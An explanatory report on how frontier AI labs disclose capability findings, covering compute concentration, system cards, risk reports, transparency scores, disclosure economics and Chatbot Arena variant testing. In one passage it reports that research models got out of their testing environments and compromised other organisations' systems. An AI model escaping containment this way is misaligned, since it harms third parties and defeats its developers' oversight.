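# Publication norms for AI capability findings when few firms can do the research

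## What is a capability finding, and who can produce one?

Publication norms for AI capability findings are the rules and habits that govern whether AI developers report what their models can do, to whom, how soon and in how much detail. In most of science such norms are old and fairly settled. Researchers write up what they find, others check it, and whoever published first gets the credit. AI developers used to follow this practice more closely than they do now. It is hard to say whether they should return to it, because some of what they learn could help criminals or speed up a commercial race, and because hardly anyone else can learn it independently.

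A frontier model is a model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Training one and testing it thoroughly takes more money and computing power than almost any university or charity has, so often only the companies that do this work, called frontier labs, know what the newest models can do. In this report, "concentrated funding" means that a few firms hold the money and computing power for frontier research.

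A capability finding is a result about what an AI model can do, how well it does it, or how fast that ability is improving. Announcements often combine such findings with methods and model releases. For example, the developers of Olmo 3.1 Think, a language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, pruned, deduplicated and curated their training text, which is a method. They also put the model online for anyone to download, which is a model release. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reports that the model did about as well on several benchmarks, including a competition mathematics exam, as a model with nearly ninety times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Only these benchmark results are capability findings. The Institute could have announced them and kept the method secret, or published the method and left the testing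 to others.

Safety findings are harder to separate from capability findings. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, treat a benchmark score as a description of a model, and a statement that the model is safe enough, or that its safeguards are adequate, as a judgement. One of their examples of a judgement is the claim that outside testers found no added help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons above some threshold. That judgement rests on a measurement of how much the model helps, which is a capability finding. A lab can publish the judgement without the measurement. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that labs almost never publish the test protocol behind such judgements or their reasons for choosing the threshold.

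What a model can do also differs from what it is inclined to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on measuring such inclinations, follows the older psychometric tradition and treats a capability as a hidden property that explains and predicts success across many tasks. Testers can't observe that property directly. They observe scores, which depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and number of attempts that the testers allow. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, says that a capability claim without its elicitation set-up is only a claim about a testing configuration. It cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which changing the elicitation on certain tasks moved the results much more than changing the model version did. So "the model cannot do this" is usually a weaker finding than it sounds, and a score reported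 without its elicitation set-up is hard to interpret.

### Depths of disclosure

A lab therefore has to decide both whether to publish a finding and how much of it to reveal (the depth of disclosure). Suppose a lab discovers that an unreleased model, which it uses or tests internally but has not offered to outsiders, is very good at finding flaws in common software.

| Depth | What the lab gives | What an outsider can do with it |
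|---|---|---|
| Existence | Word that it has a significant result about software flaws | Ask questions and prepare |
| Headline result | "The model broke 60 of 100 test programs" | Compare the figure with other labs' figures, on trust |
| Evidence | Transcripts, scores for each program, failed attempts | Look for errors and selective reporting |
| Test method | The programs, prompts, tools, number of attempts and scoring rules | Judge the test and run it on other models |
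| The model | Access to the version that the lab tested | Repeat the test and devise new ones |

Labs don't have to take these steps in order. Many let customers use a model through an API, which lets outside software send it requests, but say little about how they tested it. Outsiders can run their own experiments on such a model but may be unable to reproduce the lab's published score. API access was the most common form of release in 2025, used for 45 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted. A lab may also disclose more to some audiences than to others, for instance by showing reviewers a fuller text than the public gets.

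Anthropic was fairly forthcoming about Claude Mythos Preview, its April 2026 model. It published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside bodies, including the British government's AI Security Institute, published their own evaluations. But Anthropic redacted key sections of the risk report and relied substantially on internal methods to test capabilities, and Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that third parties still could not reproduce the safety-relevant claims. They were writing a position paper in favor of stricter conference rules, and they chose this case to support it because they think no current disclosure regime is more cooperative. Their argument therefore does not depend on Anthropic being worse than its competitors.

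### What publication normally does for science

Publication lets other people check a result, either by repeating the work or by finding flaws in it without repeating it. A dated paper also shows who found something first, and because scientists build careers on that credit, they have a reason to publish results they might otherwise keep to themselves.

Replication suffers most when only a few firms have the models and the chips. Nobody outside the lab can rerun a test on an unreleased model, and almost nobody can build an equivalent one. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a study of the human-rights consequences in the European Union, says that research groups without industrial-scale computing may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about frontier systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, a 2026 article in *Science*, the security researcher Thorsten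 Holz describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had got out of their intended testing environments and compromised other organisations' systems. He credits the labs for reporting it but objects that outsiders had no means of discovering, reproducing or verifying what had happened. He perhaps slightly overstates the difficulty of discovery, since an organisation can notice an intrusion into its own systems, but it would still have had trouble tracing the intrusion to a model that the public did not know about.

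People who cannot produce a capability finding themselves can still criticize one, though less effectively. A reader who has the test method can spot a bad test without owning any chips. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite earlier work of this kind, which showed that comparisons of how easily attacks succeed against different AI systems often rest on measurements that are not comparable. But critics can do this only if the evidence or test method is disclosed. A critic who has just the headline figure can say only that it seems high or low.

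Priority holds up best, but it puts less pressure on firms to disclose. Among a handful of firms with similar models, a public date still shows who announced first. However, a university researcher gets little from an unpublished result, whereas a firm can use one in its next model. A firm can also claim priority based on a headline that no outsider can contest.

Some findings avoid these problems because outsiders can check them without access to the model. If a model proves a theorem, any competent mathematician can check the proof, and if it finds a software flaw, the maintainers can confirm the flaw once they have the details. These checks show that the model's output is correct, but not how often the model fails at similar problems or how much help people gave it.

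Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an "evidential inversion" in which the more consequential a claim is, the less reproducible it is. They rate ordinary machine-learning results as highly reproducible, scores on capability benchmarks as moderately reproducible because the questions are often public, and conclusions about systemic risk as almost impossible to reproduce. These ratings are judgements, and the moderate rating for benchmark scores assumes that outsiders can use the model, since they would have to run the public questions on it to reproduce a score.

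### How concentrated the research is

Four companies spend the most. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, put their combined guidance for capital spending in 2026 at $720–740 billion: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. Amazon and Microsoft both restated their figures in the last week of October, as Chittum reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). The total is nearly three times what the four spent two years earlier, according to Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*. Only part of it pays for frontier research, because Amazon also builds warehouses and much of the computing capacity serves ordinary cloud customers.

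Ownership of the chips is also concentrated. The research group Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the AI computing power it tracks, up from 63% in early 2024. But OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent what they need from cloud companies, while Google and Meta use a good part of theirs for purposes other than frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates use separately from ownership. It measures use in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a fleet's peak speed.

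| Developer | Computing power in use, December 2025 (median estimate, H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges are wide because only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time, and the order of the top two could easily be reversed. Even so, the scale is clearly large. OpenAI's computing power grew roughly seventeenfold in two years, and the company has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, about three times its 2025 budget.

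Universities work with far less. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that train and run most AI models) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Some institutions have many more GPUs. The Kempner Institute at Harvard announced an expansion of its cluster to 1,144. UT Austin (2025) called Horizon, at the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), the largest academic supercomputer in the United States. Its 4,000 Blackwell GPUs were in place by July 2026, according to TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026).

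Counting each of those chips as three H100s, which is generous, gives Horizon 12,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for research and training rather than serving users. That half comes to some 870,000 H100-equivalents, and Horizon amounts to about 1.4% of it. AI researchers also share Horizon with astronomers, seismologists and particle physicists. The US National Science Foundation put its investment in Horizon at over $400 million, which the four big spenders go through in about five hours.

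Public programmes narrow the gap somewhat. Allen and Taufer report that the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers access to computing, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. But *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025), which covers more than fifty institutions, puts the yearly growth of computing capacity at about 18% for university clusters and 78% for industry. At those rates, the ratio of industry's capacity to the universities' grows by about half every year.

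Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's report, 87 came from industry (91.6%), five from industry and academia jointly, and one from academia alone. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together accounted for 42. Epoch AI picked the models by hand, and "notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", so frontier development is probably concentrated in even fewer organisations than these shares suggest.

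Two findings suggest that AI research is still possible outside the leading labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped labs together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, with OpenAI at 10–15%. It expects their share to rise, and gives a deliberately simple illustration in which two leading labs that start with a fifth of the total and grow a third faster than the world as a whole have about 80% within five years. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that papers on large general-purpose models draw more citations when their authors have more computing power, but found no strong link between computing power and whether the authors worked in a university or a company. Academics evidently still do worthwhile research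 on such models, but most of it does not require the most capable model in existence, and this section concerns findings that do.

### Computing power, access and evaluators' income

"Concentration" can mean different things in this debate, and the remedies differ. Concentration of computing power limits who can train a frontier model or run expensive experiments on one. Money can solve this problem, at least in principle, because a government could rent a large share of the chips that the top labs do not use.

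More money would not give outsiders access to unreleased models. A university with a million chips still could not test a model that exists only on a lab's servers unless the lab allowed it or a law required the lab to allow it. In the incidents Holz describes, for example, outsiders lacked information about particular research models, which more hardware would not have supplied.

Evaluators and benchmark makers also need funding. An outside tester with enough chips and full access may still depend for income on the company whose model is under test. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* asks whether universities and public-interest researchers keep enough capacity to test claims without depending on the firms they evaluate. Figures on chips and capital spending do not measure this dependence. A lab can deepen it by giving testers more free access and paid work, because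 they then have more to lose by publishing something the lab dislikes.

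## How much do the leading labs publish now?

The leading labs still publish many capability findings, but rarely in enough detail for outsiders to check them, and they have largely stopped explaining how they build their models. They now release most of these findings in their own documents, outside scientific journals.

### From open papers to withheld detail

Commercial AI research used to be unusually open. For about a decade, technology companies recruited academics partly by promising they could keep publishing, and universities built on the results, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*. The success of ChatGPT, released in late 2022, gave the companies a strong commercial reason to stop publishing.

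In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that gave the model's scores on exams and benchmarks but left out its architecture and training data. Other labs have mostly done the same since, publishing capability findings while withholding their methods.

Semafor reported that by February 2024 the top AI firms were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal rules, including a six-month wait before publishing generative AI papers it considered strategic.

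The labs have begun to release some new kinds of findings, though they have not resumed publishing their methods. For example, Anthropic now reports on models it uses only internally, and in November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a base model predicts unseen text.

### Counting papers

One way to measure openness is to count scientific papers. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor known for his work on the reliability of published research, led a July 2026 study of 317 AI companies valued at more than a billion dollars. OpenAI ranked first by citations, which is perhaps surprising because it released GPT-4 without describing how it was built. But citations build up over years, so a high rank can rest partly on papers from a more open period.

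OpenAI also faced less competition in this ranking than it would have in one that included all AI companies. The ranking covers only "unicorns", which are privately held billion-dollar start-ups, so it excludes established firms such as Google. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), an analysis of research by AI companies, found that Google and Microsoft led the industry in both publications and citations from 2010 to 2023.

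But many AI unicorns do no frontier research. The data firm PitchBook counted 372 of them in early 2025, and the ten most valuable included the payments company Stripe, the design company Canva and the video-game maker Epic Games (Fortune, *There are 372 AI unicorns right now, according to PitchBook*, 2025). Ioannidis's team may have used a different list. Still, in any sample of several hundred such companies, some publish nothing because they are hiding results and others because they have no research to publish, and a count of papers can't distinguish the two groups.

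Counts of papers and citations cannot show what a company found and kept to itself. A lab could publish dozens of well-cited papers on minor techniques and never mention its strongest model. It could also publish no papers but put detailed test results on its website, where citation databases may miss them.

### System cards

The most common of these self-published documents is the system card, which a lab releases with a model. It typically reports the model's scores on capability benchmarks, the results of tests for dangerous abilities such as helping to make weapons, and what the lab has done to prevent misuse.

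System cards are weakest on test methods. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the public documentation of 13 AI developers and found that most test their main models extensively but generally disclose too little about their methods for anyone else to repeat the tests. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. This matters particularly for capability findings, because a model trained on the test questions may score well from memory.

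A lab also writes a system card only when it releases a model, so if it keeps its best model for its own staff, the public may not learn that the model exists.

### Risk reports

Risk reports partly fill that gap. A risk report is a lab's periodic account of the dangers from all its models, including those it uses only internally. Anthropic tried out the format in 2025, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published that February, sets a schedule of one new report every three to six months. While a system card is mostly a collection of results, a risk report describes ways in which a model could cause a catastrophe and argues, with evidence, that each is unlikely.

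Anthropic's latest report, published on 14 August 2026, runs to 186 pages and covers three main dangers: models that deliberately cause harm on their own, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The blogger thezvi had doubted the value of such reports but changed position in the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, because Anthropic revealed a good deal that it did not have to, some of it alarming.

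The most important capability finding in it concerns an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2. Anthropic describes it as somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5 model and plans to use it only internally. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a general capability index it was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. He suspects that the index understates the model's abilities, since Anthropic may have built it for internal research and neglected its other skills. His guess is reasonable, but outsiders can't test it.

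Risk reports also contain admissions of failure that would fit poorly in a document accompanying a product. Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this more serious than the two items that got most of the press coverage. Those were Model 2 and the rating of misalignment risk (roughly, the risk that a model acts against what its developers intend), which Anthropic had raised from "very low" to "low".

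The reports also have gaps. The August report does not include cyberattacks among the core dangers, which thezvi found odd. Anthropic also reworded some of its risk thresholds. The one for new biological weapons now depends only on whether a model can replace scarce human experts, so ratings under the old and new wording are not strictly comparable.

Delay is another weakness. The August report covers events up to 15 July, a month before publication. If Anthropic keeps to that lag and publishes every six months, a finding made just after one cut-off date could take seven months to appear. With a report every three months, the longest delay would be four months.

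Anthropic also leaves some of its evidence out of what it publishes. Its *2025 pilot risk report* gives two grounds for redacting a passage: publishing it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. Anthropic showed the full text to METR and an internal review team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate.

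Redaction is harder to accept when the conclusion depends on the redacted evidence. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research "very low". METR read that section along with unpublished material from Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support the rating, though METR did not say it was wrong. Readers with only the public text had even less reason than METR to accept the rating.

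### Measuring the pace of development inside a lab

Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is accelerating AI development, and that only direct evidence from inside the companies can. In the same piece, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company reported that Claude was writing over 80% of the code merged into its software, that engineers were producing about eight times as much code as before, and that staff in a poll estimated their output at about four times what it would otherwise have been.

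These figures measure different things. An engineer can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress, especially if other work doesn't speed up. Anthropic said that human review of the code had already become the bottleneck.

Another objection to the poll is that people are poor judges of their own productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed Anthropic's fourfold figure. It offered a low-confidence guess that staff without AI would have to work about 1.55 times as fast to get the same benefit. Anthropic itself later said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

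In September 2026 the company proposed something more systematic. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three measurements, with a snapshot of each from inside the company:

- how much of its AI research and development AI itself performs
- how well it can oversee the actions of AI agents on its systems, and intervene in them
- how it divides its computing power between uses

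Only the first of these is strictly a capability finding. The second concerns safeguards and the third concerns resources. The third does help interpret the first, since a lab's research may speed up because its models have improved or because the lab has given research more chips.

If Anthropic regularly publishes the same three measurements, readers will notice when one worsens or disappears, whereas in an ordinary blog post a lab can report whichever number looks best that month. Readers will still depend on Anthropic's definitions and records. The company plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor the figures, with access like that of its own risk assessors. METR has already assessed Anthropic's pace once, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators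 found most informative.

For OpenAI, the closest comparable figure is its researchers' use of coding agents, AI systems that write and run code. That use, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to a note listed in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The figure shows how heavily the researchers have come to rely on AI, but not how much faster their research is going.

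### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI also publishes system cards, and Google DeepMind and xAI (now part of SpaceX) publish similar documents that they call model cards. These companies and Anthropic have also published safety policies, which California now requires of large frontier developers. A safety policy describes which abilities a lab considers dangerous and what it has promised to do if a model acquires them, but contains no test results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies as of December 2025.

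| Lab | Dangers that its policy covers | Is automated AI research listed? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI research; cyber operations | Yes |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment | Yes |
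| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | No |
| xAI | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control | No |

The last column is relevant to the pace of development. A company whose policy does not list automated research has not publicly promised to watch for it, so outsiders have less reason to expect findings about it. Meta or xAI may still measure it.

The companies' policies also differ on testing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta say in theirs that they intend to draw out a model's full abilities during tests, and they say when or how often they will run them. METR found neither statement in xAI's policy, which relies heavily on numerical benchmarks. A low score on one of xAI's dangerous-capability tests is therefore less reassuring.

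When a policy defines its thresholds clearly, a lab can report a capability very briefly. For instance, OpenAI's policy has a "High" level, which a model reaches in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. If OpenAI announces that a model is at that level, readers learn roughly what it can do without learning how to do it.

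But each lab has its own thresholds. The closest one in Anthropic's policy covers significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds both to make or obtain such weapons and to deploy them, and it includes nuclear and radiological weapons. Google DeepMind's is based on the additional harm expected compared with a world without generative AI. Three labs could therefore run the same tests on identical models and honestly report different results.

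### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic comparison of the companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and other universities have produced since 2023. Its latest edition, from December 2025, scores each company on 100 questions about its main model, giving a point for each question on which the company discloses enough. Of these questions, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its distribution and use.

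Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of them, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, wrote their own reports for the index. The researchers compiled the other six reports, including those for Anthropic and xAI. AI agents helped search for information, and people checked what the agents found. Companies could then respond to the draft results.

The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition. IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta all fell in the middle group, whose average was 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. Every frontier lab that they had also scored in 2024 did worse:

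| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |

These falls somewhat overstate the change in companies' behavior, because the researchers rewrote many of the questions for 2025. They added several on how companies acquire data, which companies disclose little about. The average also covers different companies each year. Without Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which the index had not scored before, the 2025 average would rise to about 46.

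The earlier improvement is open to doubt for a similar reason. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports for the first time, and in response companies disclosed new information relevant to an average of about 17 questions each. The 2025 scores also depend on effort, since companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. Anthropic did not write one, so its score may partly reflect what the researchers managed to find.

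The rewritten questions can't easily explain all of Meta's fall, though, because Google faced the same questions, also wrote its own report, and lost only six points. Some companies have also stopped disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

A more basic objection is that a single total counts all disclosures equally. Only four of the 100 questions are listed under capabilities. They cover which abilities the company trained for, whether it published test results at release, whether others could reproduce them, and how far the training and test data overlap. Publishing the code and prompts for a capability test earns one point, the same as disclosing how much water the data center used. Releasing the model's weights (its parameters) also earns one point, even though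 outsiders can then run whatever tests they like. Meta released the weights of Llama 4, which Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) identifies as the model on which the index judged the company. Meta's low total is therefore misleading for someone who wants to check capability findings.

A company also gets no credit for having a good reason to withhold information. For example, one question is about how a company protects its model from theft, and a full answer might help a thief. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that transparency can conflict with other values but don't say when it does.

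Finally, the index assesses released models. The 2025 edition used models from that year, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and predates Anthropic's 2026 risk reports and the company's measurements of internal development. One of the 100 questions, on how a company allocates computing power internally, partly overlaps with those measurements. But a company could earn all 100 points without mentioning a model like Model 2.

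## Why do firms publish some results and withhold others?

Firms both gain and lose by publishing. Anthropic told the public about Model 2 although no transparency index rewarded it for doing so, while Google DeepMind has started to delay some of its papers. Understanding firms' incentives helps readers guess what a lab has left out.

### The motives on each side

Publishing helps a lab hire, because researchers want credit for their work. It also helps with sales, since customers compare scores, and with investors, who want evidence that the lab is keeping up. A lab with a reputation for candor or expertise may also have more influence over policy. But rivals can learn from what a lab publishes, a plaintiff or regulator can quote it, and criminals may be able to use it.

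A single decision usually fits several of these motives, so patterns across many decisions are more informative. For example, a lab that keeps quiet about a model's skill at finding software flaws might be worried about criminals, competitors or lawsuits.

| Motive | Effect | Pattern that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Publish | Papers with named authors, including papers on methods that customers don't care about |
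| Sales | Publish | Flattering scores on launch day, on tasks that customers pay for |
| Investors | Publish | Announcements that cluster before funding rounds |
| Reputation and policy influence | Publish | Findings that support the lab's position on a pending law, or admissions that make it look candid |
| Trade secrets | Withhold | Scores without methods, and publication once rivals have caught up |
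| Legal exposure | Withhold | Less disclosure after a lawsuit, and more where the law protects the discloser |
| Safety | Withhold | Silence even about impressive results, with private warnings to those at risk |

Knowing who else received a withheld finding makes it easier to tell whether a lab withheld it for safety or commercial reasons. A lab that fears criminals has good reason to warn the firms whose software is at risk, and perhaps its rivals, whereas a lab guarding a trade secret would tell neither. The timing of publication is also a clue, because a trade secret loses most of its value once competitors have caught up, while a danger to the public lasts until someone has fixed the weakness or built a defense.

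By this standard Google DeepMind's rules look mainly commercial. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post by a participant in the MATS research programme, reports that former researchers told the Financial Times the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rival models. A fixed six-month delay also makes more sense for trade secrets, which lose value over time, than for hazards, which may stay dangerous. But the researchers' accounts come from people who left the company, and its managers may have had other reasons as well.

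### The economics of voluntary disclosure

Since around 1980, economists have studied a simpler version of the problem, in which a firm knows its own quality and can either prove it to outsiders or stay silent. The firm can't lie, perhaps because an auditor would catch it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that every firm will disclose under these conditions.

Suppose a firm's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If every firm stayed silent, investors would value each at the average, 50, so any firm above 50 would do better to disclose. Once those firms have disclosed, the silent ones average only 25, so any firm above 25 wants to disclose too. The next average is 12.5, and so on down to zero. Economists call this unravelling. Investors treat silence as bad news because they assume that a firm with anything good to report would have reported it.

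Real firms keep plenty to themselves. In 1983 Robert Verrecchia offered an explanation, which Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets out in a simplified form. Disclosure has a cost, *c*, which may be the expense of verifying the result or the harm done when competitors learn it. A firm of quality *x* that discloses ends up with *x* − *c*, so it discloses only if that is at least what investors would pay for a silent firm. The threshold *T* is the quality at which a firm is indifferent:

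*T* − *c* = the average quality of firms below *T*

If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, the average below *T* is *T*/2. So *T* − *c* = *T*/2, which gives *T* = 2*c*.

| Cost of disclosure | Firms that disclose | Value that investors put on a silent firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 0 |
| 10 | Those above 20 | 10 |
| 30 | Those above 60 | 30 |
| 50 or more | None | 50 |

Only the weakest firms withhold their results when disclosure would do modest harm to their business, but all firms do when the harm would be large, and outsiders then learn nothing from a firm's silence. This would explain why labs publish benchmark scores, which do them little harm to reveal, but not training methods, which would do them a lot.

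Verrecchia's model also implies that firms would be better off if they could all promise to keep quiet. Disclosure moves money from weak firms to strong ones but doesn't change the average price. When *c* is 10, four-fifths of firms disclose and bear the cost, so a firm that doesn't yet know its own quality expects to be 8 points worse off than if no firm disclosed. Society may still gain, because any cost that comes from rivals learning something useful is a benefit to those rivals.

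Ronald Dye suggested another explanation in 1985. Investors may not know whether the firm has any result to report, so a firm with bad news can pass for one with no news. If there is an even chance that the firm has no result, then in the example above it discloses only qualities above about 41, even though disclosure is free. Labs are often in this position with private tests, because nobody outside the lab will miss a score from a test they have never heard of. Buyers do expect a score on any well-known benchmark and will notice if it is missing.

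### When high capability is unwelcome news

In all these models the audience likes high quality. Investors and customers want more capable AI models, but a regulator may respond to a very capable one by delaying its release. Smith cites a 1990 paper by Alfred Wagenhofer on cases like this, where good news makes another party more likely to take an action that harms the firm. Wagenhofer found equilibria in which firms disclose only moderate values.

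A small change to the worked example has the same effect. Keep the disclosure cost at 10, but suppose that a regulator will block the product of any firm that discloses a quality above 80, so that the firm loses everything it stood to gain. No firm above 80 will then disclose. The silent group now consists of the firms from 0 to *T*, which average *T*/2, and those from 80 to 100, which average 90. The condition for the threshold becomes:

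*T* − 10 = (*T* × *T*/2 + 20 × 90) / (*T* + 20)

Only firms between about 54 and 80 now disclose, whereas every firm above 20 did before. Investors value a silent firm at about 44, up from 10, because it may be one of the best. Many mediocre firms that would have had to disclose can now stay silent, since investors can't distinguish them from silent strong ones.

About 27% of the silent firms are above 80, and none of the disclosing firms are, so the threat of action has led firms to withhold the findings the regulator most wanted. The example assumes that the regulator acts only on what firms disclose. A regulator that inspected every silent firm would find the strong ones, but nearly three-quarters of its inspections would be of firms below 54.

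Bond and Zeng (2018) derive a similar pattern in *Silence is Safest* without assuming that anyone punishes high quality. In their model, the firm doesn't know whether its audience is, for example, an investor who likes high cash flows or a tax authority that would tax them. An extreme result would help the firm greatly with one audience and hurt it with the other, so a risk-averse firm discloses middling results and withholds extreme ones.

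There is some evidence of this pattern in other industries. Bond and Zeng cite one study in which the top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely, and another in which the highest-rated restaurants did not display their hygiene ratings. These studies support the pattern more than the explanation, though, because students and diners don't punish quality, and a famous school may stay silent because it has no need to advertise.

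Firms also volunteer more bad news than the standard models predict. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or may fear a lawsuit if bad news comes out late. Either motive could help explain why Anthropic admitted that its bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months. Fear of regulators or a wish to impress customers would not have led it to do so.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

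In the economic models, each firm has one result, which it either reveals or hides. A lab has many results and can publish only the best, which can give a wrong overall impression even if every published number is true.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, looked for selective publication on Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking of AI models. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the votes into a score for each model that accounts for the strength of its opponents. The researchers combined records of two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also scraped contests from the site to identify unreleased models that companies were testing under false names.

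"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4, and ten that Google tested between January and March 2025. Adding Meta's entries on a separate ranking for image tasks brought its total to 43. The paper found none from academic labs. A company could test its variants, publish the score of the one it liked best and withhold the rest.

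Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good, because each score is partly luck and the company keeps the luckiest. To show this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

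LMArena, which runs the ranking, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the margins of error on the identical copies overlapped, so their scores did not really differ. It also said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and let any provider enter as many variants as the system could handle. It estimated that scores would be inflated by about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that the inflation would shrink to nothing as new votes came in. The paper's simulation had put the gain far higher, but LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread between variants themselves.

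LMArena is right about the simulation, which is the weakest part of the paper. The paper gives two conflicting results for it, a gain of about 100 points from ten variants and a gain of about 50 from twenty. But the problem remains even if the margins overlap, because a company that picks the best of many scores is exploiting random error. The margins on the identical copies were roughly 20 points either way. If these are ordinary 95% intervals, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high on average. That is less than the simulation suggested, and new votes would gradually remove it, but it is larger than the gap between the two identical copies, which was enough to move a model past four competitors.

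Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on LMArena's ranking and had complained that the site showed its models too rarely. LMArena depends on people trusting its scores. It noted that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

They agree, however, that companies test several variants and that LMArena publishes results only for models the public can use. LMArena defends this as a way to help companies find their best model. That is a fair reason to test variants, but not to keep the other scores secret. New votes can correct the winner's score, but readers can't learn from them how many variants lost, or whether the winner is better in general or just better at pleasing Arena voters.

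Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. LMArena promised only to state its rules more clearly and, if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, to label its model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes after release.

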